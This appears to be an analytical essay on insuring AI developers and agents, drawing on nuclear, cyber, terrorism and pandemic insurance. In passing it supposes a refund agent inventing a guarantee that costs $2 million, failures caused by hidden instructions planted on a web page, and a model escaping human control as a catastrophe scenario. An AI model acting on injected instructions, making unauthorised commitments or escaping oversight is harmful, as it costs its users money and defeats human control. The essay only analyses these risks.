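Suppose another company's refund agent serves 500 retailers, and a faulty update harms all of them. The company's policy has a retention of $250,000 and a limit of $5 million, both per loss, and no annual cap. The amount the insurer owes depends on whether the harm counts as one loss or 500.

| Cost to each retailer | Total cost | Insurer pays if one loss | Insurer pays if 500 losses |
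|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $10 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| $400,000 | $200 million | $5 million | $75 million |

If each retailer loses $20,000, the company wants to count them as one loss, because 500 separate losses would all fall below the retention. If each loses $400,000, the company wants to count 500 losses and the insurer wants to count one. An annual cap of $5 million would remove the dispute over large losses but not the one over small losses.

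Policies use an aggregation clause to combine related claims into one, but courts have argued for decades about what makes claims related. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Judges traditionally consider whether losses happened close together in time and place, which helps little when an AI agent makes the same mistake in 40 countries over three months.

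The clause could instead specify what must connect losses for them to count as one. If it combined all losses from "the same model", a year of unrelated mistakes might count as one loss. If it combined losses from "the same error", the parties could dispute whether wrong refunds at 300 retailers and leaked addresses at the other 200 came from one error. A clause tied to the update would be easier to apply, because the update has a date and a version number. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that policies specify whether false statements traceable to one bad dataset count as a single loss. They invite discussion of the wording but do not offer a finished clause.

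Even a perfect clause protects the insurer only within one policy. If the faulty update came from a model provider, other policyholders will also have claims.

### Who can prove that the model failed?

Suppose the refund company's policy excludes failures of the upstream model, as Trout and colleagues recommend. The company's agent then invents a lifetime guarantee and pays out $2 million under it. The insurer blames the provider's model and refuses to pay. The company says its own instructions confused the agent, because the exclusion would not apply if they caused the loss.

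An investigator could rerun the conversation on the provider's model without the company's software, giving the model only a plain statement of each retailer's rules. Suppose the model alone invents a guarantee in 20 of 1,000 runs, while the full product does so in 200. About 90% of the failures depend on something the company added, so the product probably caused the failure. If the model alone instead fails in 150 runs, about three-quarters of the failures would have happened anyway, and the exclusion probably applies.

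But the model contributed to the loss in both cases, so if the policy excludes losses "arising out of" a model failure, the insurer might not have to pay in either. An exclusion that applied only when the model would probably have failed without the company's additions would leave the company with more useful cover.

The test requires the exact inputs, the retailers' data and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. The investigator must also check any extra training data and whether the company's instructions put undue pressure on the model. Sometimes the cause lies outside both companies, for example in hidden instructions on a web page that has since disappeared. Trout and colleagues conclude that the exclusion is "effectively unenforceable" unless the insurer requires proper logs, and that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation.

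In the United States, the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Missing logs make this harder, which gives the developer a reason to keep poor logs. If the policy makes logging a condition of cover, a developer with missing logs risks losing its cover. Armilla, which sells AI cover, advises buyers to ask whether their policy defines how to decide that AI caused a loss or lets the insurer decide after a claim.

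A parametric trigger can avoid disputes over claims by paying a fixed amount when a specified event occurs. The Geneva Association reports that some insurers are experimenting with these triggers. A policy might pay $100,000 whenever an AI refund agent is offline for more than eight hours, whatever the cause. This works for outages, but it's hard to define a trigger for bad advice, and the fixed payment may be much higher or lower than the actual loss.

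### What the buyer gives up

An upstream exclusion should make a policy much cheaper. The refund company's $90,000 premium included a 25% surcharge for accumulation. Without that surcharge, the premium would be $72,000. If 30% of expected claims came from upstream failures, the fair price would then fall to about $50,000. A buyer offered only a 10% discount for accepting the exclusion should refuse the exclusion or negotiate a larger discount.

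Even at a fair price, the buyer loses protection against failures in the provider's model, where it has the least control. It can fix its own instructions and permissions, but it can't repair the model. California also bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The buyer could therefore owe its customers for a failure that its insurer excludes, and it may recover little from the provider. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, cap most liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

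Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not events that could cause widespread losses at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once. Insurers therefore have a good reason to exclude such events, but a developer's policy may then not cover the loss most likely to bankrupt it, such as lawsuits from all its customers after one bad update.

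John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad AI exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Developers would do better with narrow exclusions and explicit sub-limits, even low ones, because they could then see which losses they must fund themselves. The refund company should also check whether its policy excludes promises made in contracts. If so, the indemnities of up to $1 million that the company gave each of its 200 customers may be uninsured, however well its agent performs in tests.

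## How well has this worked for other risks with few losses?

Insurers have also priced nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics with hardly any past claims to guide them. Their record can be judged on whether they charged roughly the right price and, separately, on whether their assessments made policyholders safer. An insurer that overcharges its clients and never visits them can make money without preventing any accidents.

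Profits are weak evidence of a correct price if the main danger is a rare disaster. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in premiums, pays $50 million in ordinary claims, and faces a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $5 billion. The catastrophe adds an average of $100 million a year to claims, so the insurer should expect to pay out 150% of its premiums. But it has an 82% chance of going ten years without the catastrophe, and its loss ratio would then be a healthy 50% each year.

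Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews all four records in an appendix. It concludes that insurers price even catastrophic risks competently when they know they are covering them, but fail badly on risks they never thought of.

### How nuclear insurers assess a plant

US utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry it and provided a government backstop for larger losses. Insurers shared the risk through pools that later became American Nuclear Insurers. The first policies covered up to $60 million, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us*.

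American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has engineers inspect plants to gather information for pricing and recommend ways to prevent losses (*Engineering for Safety*). Forbes (1980), who worked at ANI, wrote that these inspections focused on a plant's programmes and management, to complement the regulator's inspections. Besides meltdowns, ANI was concerned about claims over routine exposure to radiation at work, which were becoming more likely.

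ANI uses its inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. Trout's appendix reports that this factor correlates with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. The appendix doesn't say how strong the correlation is.

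The correlation suggests that ANI can tell which plants other experts consider well run. But the three organisations don't form their views independently, because ANI keeps in touch with the other two to avoid duplicating work. Agreement among inspectors also doesn't prove that any of them can predict accidents, and there have been too few serious accidents to check.

The pools were cautious about learning from rare losses. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper, describes a rating plan that gave full credibility to losses within normal limits. Losses above those limits made up half of expected claims, but the plan gave them no weight until 20 years of premiums exceeded $12 million, and never gave them more than 50%.

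The liability pool also refunded premiums that turned out to be too high. It held the part of each premium meant for claims and, after ten years, returned whatever it hadn't needed, according to Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. An AI insurer could offer a similar refund when it and the developer disagree about the price. But the delay would reduce the refund's value. At 1980 interest rates, a dollar due in ten years was worth 34 cents.

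Nuclear insurers could also afford to misjudge the risk. Chernick and colleagues calculated that a single nuclear accident in 1980 could have cost the insurance pools at most $460 million, half of it reinsured abroad. The remaining $230 million was about 4% of that year's profits for a group of large US insurers. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, pool members barely mentioned it in their annual reports and wrote much more about hurricanes.

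Insurers now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which Trout sees as a sign of growing confidence, but the cover they provide for each plant has not kept up with inflation. The required liability cover rose to $500 million per large reactor in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Consumer prices had risen about elevenfold since 1957, so the original $60 million would be worth more than $500 million today.

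### One serious accident in 400 reactor-years?

The original documents support much less than Trout claims about the accuracy of nuclear insurance pricing. Trout writes that this pricing was "remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s", and the strongest evidence given is a comparison with a government estimate. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years, while the Rasmussen Report, a 1975 government study, had estimated one every 20,000. According to Trout's appendix, a 1992 analysis of historical accidents showed that the insurers were more accurate.

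The 1981 study is the one by Chernick and colleagues, who were estimating for the NRC what it would cost to insure plants against having to close early. For $300 million of property cover, the pool charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year per reactor. Take $1.4 million, near the middle. About 70% was left after expenses, and about 75% of past losses had come from accidents that used up the whole limit. The implied frequency of such accidents is

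$1.4 million × 0.7 × 0.75 / $300 million ≈ 1/408

The researchers made similar calculations for liability cover, adjusting for investment income and refunds. Their estimate was about 1 in 400, with a range from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

But these premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, large US reactors had run for 416 reactor-years with one such accident, so anyone could have reached the insurers' estimate by dividing one by 416. The 75% figure also came from a loss record dominated by Three Mile Island. The study therefore can't show that insurers had foreseen the accident.

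In 1973, Denenberg used the pool's liability rates to derive a major accident frequency of 1 in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues doubted the method because it relied on the price of the last million dollars of cover, which operators had to buy anyway. If Denenberg's figure is roughly right, insurers thought a major accident was about four times as likely after Three Mile Island as before it.

The insurers may still have been closer than the government. The chance of at least one accident in 416 reactor-years is 22% at the insurers' rate of 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, but only 2% at the government's rate of 1 in 20,000. However, the Rasmussen Report allowed for its estimate to be off by a factor of five either way, and at 1 in 4,000 the chance is 10%. Its estimate also covered only core melts, whereas an accident can cost an insurer its full limit without a core melt. Chernick and colleagues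 therefore called the two sets of estimates "not necessarily inconsistent".

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) is a memo from the NRC's staff to its chairman, and it doesn't mention insurers. It describes how the staff studied precursors, which are real events that could have led to reactor core damage. They estimated the chance that each event would have done so, then added up the chances for each year. The total for 1979 was 1.05, of which Three Mile Island accounted for 1.

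The staff trusted the downward trend after the 1970s but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute frequency, which is needed to judge whether the insurers or the Rasmussen Report was right. They had not yet determined whether precursors could be used to estimate the industry's overall risk. Trout infers that the insurers were right, but the memo does not say so.

According to NRC (1983) correspondence, INPO disputed an earlier precursor study, which it thought had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of 30. INPO's own estimate was probably too low, because INPO counted extra years of operation up to 1982 but not the precursors from those years. INPO also assumed that the repairs made since Three Mile Island would work.

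Later experience doesn't fit the insurers' estimate of 1 in 400 either. The United States had roughly 100 reactors over the four decades after 1981. At the insurers' rate, they should have had about ten further serious accidents, but no core has been damaged since 1979. Perhaps the plants became much safer, or the estimate was too high from the start. The evidence does indicate that the insurers collected enough to cover Three Mile Island and stay profitable.

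### Who made nuclear plants safer?

Trout credits insurers with a large part in reducing critical nuclear incidents by more than a factor of ten. Taylor's memo instead credits the NRC, INPO and the utilities. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required clearer emergency procedures, better control rooms, and changes that made the backup system for supplying cooling water between five and 100 times as reliable. INPO evaluated plants and tracked unplanned shutdowns, and the utilities improved maintenance at their plants. The staff concluded that nobody could measure how much each of the three had contributed to the improvement.

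ANI's inspections may have helped too. *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), a dissertation with case studies of nuclear power, pollution and healthcare cybersecurity, concludes that insurance can improve safety in emerging technologies. But three sets of inspectors visited the same plants, so it is very hard to isolate the effect of any one.

The comparison with AI is weakest here. A reactor needs a licence, runs for decades and changes slowly, so an inspection remains useful for years. The state also does much of the inspecting. No US agency licenses frontier models, and an insurer's report on one may be out of date within months. The insurance pool also includes 95 reactors, according to the NRC, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. Trout points out that AI has one advantage, because an insurer can stress-test a live AI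 system cheaply but can't cause an accident at a power plant as a test.

AI insurers could also borrow the precursor method. They might ask experts how likely each near miss was to become a major loss, and add up the probabilities for each developer. The estimates would be rough, and insurers would need developers to report their near misses.

### What cyber insurers' loss ratios show

Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years. In 2017, two malware outbreaks hit insurers: WannaCry cost them about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion. Yet the US cyber loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. In an appendix, Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had allowed for such events. Trout draws the same conclusion from the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion without a large rise in premiums, according to early reports.

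The 2017 figure is weaker evidence of good pricing than it looks. By the appendix's standard, a loss ratio below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much. Much of NotPetya's cost also fell outside cyber policies, so the figure doesn't show that cyber insurers priced those losses well. The drug maker Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

The insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies had varied but tolerable results. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100%. Even the worst-hit insurers rarely exceeded 130%, and they usually recovered within a year or two. The best quarter of large cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 29%.

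Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response to an unexpected wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Trout, in an appendix, blames the pandemic, because sudden remote work left security gaps and criminals exploited people's anxiety with fake public advice. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the wave to 2019 and 2020, and the pandemic can't explain claims from 2019.

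Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. Trout's explanation could account for this, but so could insurers' new security requirements, if they reduced losses. Either way, cyber insurers discovered their mistake quickly because they had thousands of policyholders and renewed most policies every year. Insurers of downstream AI developers could learn the same way, but an insurer of six frontier developers could undercharge for a decade before a claim revealed it.

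### Did cyber insurance improve security?

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. At the time, officials expected insurers to learn from claims which safeguards worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues more generally that private insurers can set standards and monitor safety where courts and government agencies lack the information.

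Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) argues that this plan failed for cyber insurance. Companies kept most incidents secret, and attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers relied on long questionnaires to assess applicants. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers eventually based premiums on revenue and industry. Better security earned little or no discount, so the premium gave companies little reason to invest in it.

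Competition made this worse, because brokers and customers resisted intrusive assessments and could take their business elsewhere. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards prevented losses. Sometimes they didn't know which safeguards a client had in place when it was attacked, because the lawyers they had hired to manage the investigation didn't want a written record that a plaintiff might obtain.

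Lawyers could save cyber insurers a lot of money. A 2015 study found that companies that had a data breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and only $170,000 on notifying people. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped clients limit their liability without doing much to prevent attacks.

They expect AI to be harder. Generative models and agents can fail in many more ways than a computer network can, few insurers employ people who could audit them, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. A victim may never learn that AI played a part, for example if a criminal used it to write malware. They make exceptions for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to count, and for narrow performance guarantees. They also concede that AI accidents, unlike cyberattacks, often involve no adversary, which in theory makes them easier to predict.

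In a 2025 IBM study, 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls. Schwarcz and Wolff cite this to show how hard AI is to secure, but it could support the opposite conclusion, because an underwriter can check for access controls. To know whether a discount for having these controls is justified, the underwriter would also need to know how many companies without a breach lacked them.

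Trout accepts much of this criticism, including the point about lawyers, but replies that, as noted earlier, even a crude premium discourages developers from deploying AI too widely. Trout also argues that insurers can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it is worth. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against hidden instructions. Many cyber insurers also scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire.

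The first reply is correct in principle, but the effect is probably small. At the class rate used earlier, $4 per $1,000 of revenue, insurance costs a developer 0.4% of its sales. That would hardly slow a company whose sales are doubling every year. A frontier developer's premium would also barely reflect its worst risks, because the insurer charges only for losses up to the policy's limit, as with the earlier $100 million policy.

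The second reply is stronger because an underwriter can refuse to insure an agent that pays large refunds without approval, even if nobody can calculate the right discount for fixing that flaw. Schwarcz and Wolff would object that the underwriter may choose the wrong safeguard or fail to notice when the developer removes it. Continuous monitoring could solve only the second problem, and cyber insurers were slow to adopt it. CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify clients' safeguards.

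Abraham and Sharkey expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. That growth would help developers that need cover, but it might not make AI safer. Both sides of the dispute want governments to require more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that US officials spent two decades hoping insurers would collect data on attacks before Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure operators to report them.

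### Terrorism cover at no extra charge

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without prompting much reaction. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage, making them the most expensive event in insurance history at the time.

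After the September 11 attacks, insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The danger had not grown that much in a few months, so at least one of the two prices must have been badly wrong. Banks often require terrorism cover before they lend, so the shortage stopped major construction projects until the government stepped in.

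Individual assessment could have done little to prevent these losses, because neither the underwriter nor the owner of an office tower controlled whether someone flew an aircraft into it. AI developers have much more influence over their own risks, which makes assessing them more useful. The warning for AI insurers is that insurers had promised to pay for terrorism without charging for it or limiting how much they could lose, as they now do for many AI losses under silent policies.

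### Two results from one pandemic

Covid-19 affected life insurers and property insurers very differently. Life insurers came through fairly well. They already modelled epidemics, and European solvency rules required them to hold capital against one.

Property insurers lost heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic on business interruption cover, which replaces a company's income when it has to close. Many had not foreseen long lockdowns or the supply problems that followed. Others had considered the danger and thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that the wording did not. AI insurers could easily make the same drafting mistake when they exclude failures of an upstream model.

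The pandemic is an imperfect analogy for a shared AI defect. Government orders closed businesses in whole countries at once, and no insurer or client could reverse them. An AI provider might fix a defect in its model within days, and the defect would not affect companies that use another provider. But silent AI losses could reach insurers through several kinds of policy, as pandemic losses did.

### Known and unknown unknowns

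Trout explains these results by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. A known unknown is a danger that insurers recognise but can't measure well, such as a reactor accident. An unknown unknown is one they have not considered, such as an attack on the scale of September 11. Trout adds that governments, markets and other businesses missed the same dangers, so the failures may reflect the limits of anyone's foresight.

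The distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns is much easier to apply after a loss than before. Insurers knew about terrorism and had paid claims for it, so only the possible size of an attack was unknown. British insurers had already begun to withdraw terrorism cover after bombs in London in 1992. With hindsight, one can call almost any surprise an unknown unknown by defining the danger narrowly enough, or call a loss that insurers survived a known unknown and credit them with pricing it.

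A fairer test uses only facts that someone could have checked in advance: whether insurers had named the danger, and whether they had charged or set aside capital for it.

| Danger | Named beforehand? | Charge or capital? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor accidents | Yes | Yes | Profitable despite Three Mile Island |
| Deaths in a pandemic | Yes | Yes | Life insurers coped fairly well |
| Ransomware in 2019 and 2020 | Yes | Yes, but too little | Many premiums doubled or tripled |
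| Terrorism in the US before 2001 | Yes, but not on that scale | No | $32.5 billion in claims |
| Business closures in a pandemic | Sometimes, in exclusions that failed | Usually not | Heavy losses |

Insurers had named terrorism and ransomware as dangers, and some had named pandemics in their exclusions, but they still suffered large unexpected losses. They did better where they had also charged for the danger or held capital against it, although the charge for ransomware was far too small. Five cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule, but before selling a policy, an insurer can at least check whether it is charging for the dangers it has named or holding capital against them.

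Researchers and developers have publicly described many possible AI catastrophes, so few of them would be unknown in the ordinary sense. But insurers don't charge specifically for AI losses under silent policies, so that cover resembles terrorism insurance in 2000 more than nuclear insurance in 1981. A policy that names AI, lists the scenarios behind its price and caps the total payout is closer to the nuclear model.

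Trout recommends that insurers rehearse catastrophes, as a US terrorism insurance programme already requires. An insurer could keep a dated list of AI scenarios, with the amount of premium assigned to each. After a large loss, it could use the list, rather than memory, to check whether it had missed the danger, underestimated its frequency or misjudged its cost.

Such exercises may also reduce the supply of insurance. Trout expects that insurers who become aware of a catastrophic AI risk will often exclude it, as US insurers did with terrorism after 2001.

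## What cover can AI developers buy, and who bears the rest?

Insurers that exclude catastrophes can still cover ordinary failures, and in 2026 several sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Most of these policies suit downstream developers. Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but far less than they could owe. A very large loss would therefore fall mainly on their shareholders, on victims who are not fully compensated, or on taxpayers.

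### Policies for downstream developers

Affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses, is still new, and Trout and colleagues find it inconsistent across insurers. They put the largest limits at about $50 million. Start-ups working with established insurers sell much of this cover, and each seller relies on different evidence.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
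| AIUC, with Beazley as insurer | Losses caused by AI agents | Controls and quarterly tests under AIUC-1 |
| Armilla, through Lloyd's | AI liability | Independent certification of the system |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Records of past AI lawsuits |
| Munich Re, alone or with Mosaic | Errors above a guaranteed rate | Past performance of one model on one task |

The voice company ElevenLabs, one of the few publicly named customers, bought cover through AIUC for the voice agents it sells to businesses. Underwriters can't learn anything about claims from the announcement of the purchase.

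The refund company could probably find its $5 million of cover in this market. It would have more trouble insuring the $200 million in indemnities it has promised its customers, which is four times the largest limit. A broker can get past one insurer's maximum by building a "tower", in which one insurer pays the first $10 million of a loss, another pays the next $15 million, and so on. The insurers higher up often rely on the assessment of the one at the bottom, so if that insurer misjudges a developer, the others can make the same mistake.

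Trout and colleagues think insurance towers for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, tests and catastrophe models. AIUC would profit from that growth. Even $1 billion would be 20 times the largest limit now on sale.

They also cite surveys in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for frontier AI, and about 60% had slowed adoption because they feared errors. People readily say they want insurance before they know the premium, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to sales. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and the association of US state insurance regulators to collect figures on AI policies, premiums and loss ratios. Until someone publishes such figures, outsiders can't tell whether insurers have sold thousands of these policies or a few dozen.

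### Anthropic's and OpenAI's insurance

A company must describe its main risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

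An insurer that lacks capacity can bring in partners with more money, but the extra money doesn't help if none of them has the expertise to judge the risk.

Companies fill these filings with warnings, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so Anthropic's warning doesn't show that any insurer turned it down. The copyright settlement is firmer evidence, because Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A federal judge approved the $1.5 billion payment in July, according to *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (ABC News, 2026). If Anthropic had held $500 million of cover, paid in full, it would still have owed $1 billion. Higher limits might not have helped much, because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and an insurer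 could try to use that exclusion in a case about pirated books.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities. An underwriter can work out the most the refund company could owe, because it promised each customer at most $1 million, but nobody can do that for an uncapped promise. If 1,000 customers faced lawsuits over similar output from the same model, Anthropic might have to pay in all 1,000 cases. Its insurer would pay no more than the policy limit, and Anthropic would bear the rest.

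The filing also discloses an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, and rising costs for directors and officers insurance. Selling shares will increase Anthropic's need for this insurance, since public shareholders often sue when a share price falls.

Less is public about OpenAI. The 2025 *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's shortage of insurance put its cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, although one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. The company had considered self-insurance, which means setting aside money for its own losses, and had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own. These accounts come from unnamed people, and OpenAI may have changed its arrangements since.

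### What insurers would charge

For *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asked insurers about a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. The 6% to 10% range mentioned earlier comes from their answers. They thought the market would probably fail much above $500 million, meaning that a developer could not buy the cover at any realistic price. The table applies the 6% to 10% range, and the usual rates for technology companies, to a $300 million limit.

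| Type of cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium for $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $900,000 to $9 million |
| Catastrophes at a frontier developer | 6% to 10% | $18 million to $30 million |

At first sight, these prices imply that insurers are very worried. Suppose a catastrophe always uses up the whole limit, and insurers aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. A price of 6% to 10% of the limit then implies that each developer has a 2.4% to 6% chance of a catastrophe each year. With six developers, insurers would expect a catastrophe about every three to seven years.

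But insurers who think a catastrophe is very unlikely could also charge the same prices. At the 10% return assumed for the $100 million policy, holding enough capital to pay the full $300 million would cost at least $27 million a year. That is more than the lowest suggested premium and most of the highest. The quotes are therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous insurers think frontier AI is.

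These figures are also weak evidence of what a policy would cost. The insurers gave them in conversation, without having to honour a quote or settle the wording. An insurer may name a high price to end a discussion about business it doesn't want, or a low one because it hopes to enter the market. Trout later joined AIUC, which would benefit if lawmakers concluded that frontier developers are insurable. The $500 million threshold is an opinion about a market that hardly exists. It is consistent with the roughly $400 million to $500 million that Aon's Kevin Kalinich thought insurers could absorb from one company's agent, but insurers and brokers talk to each other, so the two estimates may not be independent.

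### Why a large developer may not buy

A large developer may not want a policy even at a fair price. Insurance replaces an unpredictable loss with a predictable premium, which is worth little to a very rich company. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so a $100 million loss would cost it less than 0.1% of that. Under the $100 million policy priced earlier, a developer would pay $13.3 million a year and get back $8 million on average, so going without would save it an average of $5.3 million a year. However, Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so not all of its money is available to cover losses.

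The developer also knows more than the insurer, because it has its own incident logs and has tested models that nobody outside has seen. If its engineers privately think the policy would pay out $3 million a year on average, not $8 million, the policy looks overpriced and the developer refuses it. If they think the figure is $20 million, the developer buys at once. An insurer with only six potential customers can't learn from claims how often this happens, as one with thousands could, so it should worry about any developer that seems keen to buy.

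An AI developer could cause losses larger than it could ever pay, which makes it what economists call "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer with $150 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only $150 billion, so its average cost is $150 million. A safety programme that halved that chance would be worth $500 million a year to the world but only $75 million to the developer. If the programme cost $300 million a year, a developer that cared only about money would not pay for it.

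A $500 million policy would not change this. The insurer's average cost would be $500,000 a year, so it would pay at most $250,000 a year to halve the danger. Insurance can make up for what the developer cannot pay only if the policy limit is close to the possible damage, and nobody sells a limit that high.

Trout lists other reasons why developers might take too little care, including overconfident founders and the hope that the government would rescue a company it considered too important to lose. These also make developers less eager to buy insurance. But large companies often buy insurance for the services that come with it, such as lawyers and claims handling, and some customers require their suppliers to be insured.

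A captive can satisfy those customers at a lower cost. The developer sets up its own insurance company, pays it premiums and has it handle claims. The captive can buy reinsurance, and it keeps the profit an outside insurer would have made. It can also get information easily, because its owner already has the incident logs.

But a captive doesn't move the risk to anyone else. If the developer pays its captive $50 million a year, the captive will need 30 years, ignoring interest, to save $1.5 billion, the amount of one copyright settlement. The captive's managers also report to the company whose risks they price. If they concluded that a new model was too dangerous to insure, the chief executive could overrule them.

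### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary insurance to cover the worst possibilities, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or a model that escapes human control. One of their suggestions is a mutual for frontier developers, an insurer owned by its customers. US nuclear operators already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers long shutdowns and damage to their plants.

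A mutual needs an accurate price less than an ordinary insurer does. Suppose six developers each pay it $50 million a year and promise up to $1 billion more after a large loss. After ten years without a claim, the mutual would hold $3 billion and could call on its members for up to $6 billion more. The members could refund themselves if the premiums proved too high, and would pay the difference later if they proved too low. Either way, the money stays among the six companies, so no outside insurer has to risk its own money on a guess about how often losses will occur.

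The mutual still needs to assess its members to divide losses fairly. If all six pay equal shares of a $600 million loss, the careless developer that caused it pays only $100 million, the same as each of the five that did nothing wrong.

Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for all the major developers. If it were the only insurer, a developer that disliked its questions couldn't switch to a less demanding one. It could also fund safety research without rival insurers using the results for free. Developers might accept this scrutiny because an AI accident like Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, including that of careful companies.

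The main objection is that developers would control the organisation that inspects them. They compete fiercely and have secrets to protect, so they might agree to keep the inspections shallow. The mutual could also be unable to pay claims when its members needed the money. If a shared flaw caused large losses at four of the six members, the mutual would have to collect billions from companies already in trouble. Trout doubts that the developers will form such an insurer without government intervention.

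### A compulsory pool of insurers

Governments could instead require insurers to share the risk through a pool. Each member would take a small part of every policy, as in the nuclear pools, and a law could make membership a condition of selling liability insurance. If 50 insurers shared a $5 billion policy equally, each could lose at most $100 million on it.

A pool would help with missing information because it needs only one team of underwriters. Fifty insurers would not each have to hire people who understand frontier models, and developers would have to open their records only to that team. The pool would also gather records of all claims and near misses in one place. Insurers in the pool couldn't undercut one another with careless assessments.

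However, combining the underwriters creates no new evidence about catastrophes. It also leaves the 50 insurers with one opinion, so if the pool's team overlooks a danger, they all do. Separate underwriters might disagree, which would give someone a reason to check.

The strongest objection is that insurers would be forced to join. An insurer that believes the price is too low can normally refuse the risk. If the law forces it to take a share, the capital that backs its home and car policies must also back a risk that its own underwriters would have rejected. Some insurers might stop selling liability insurance to avoid joining, which would make ordinary cover scarcer. A voluntary pool would avoid these problems, but it might not attract enough members to reach $5 billion.

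### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that developers could raise the money from investors. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass part of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors.

For an AI bond, the developer would set up a separate company, and investors might put $400 million into it. The company would hold the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a fixed percentage every year. If there's no catastrophe before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. If there is one, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. The developer doesn't have to worry that an insurer will fail to pay, because the money is already set aside.

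Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. Buyers of existing catastrophe bonds want roughly two to five times the expected loss, and more for risks that nobody can model well. For AI, Reti and Weil add four to six times the expected loss to the expected loss itself:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

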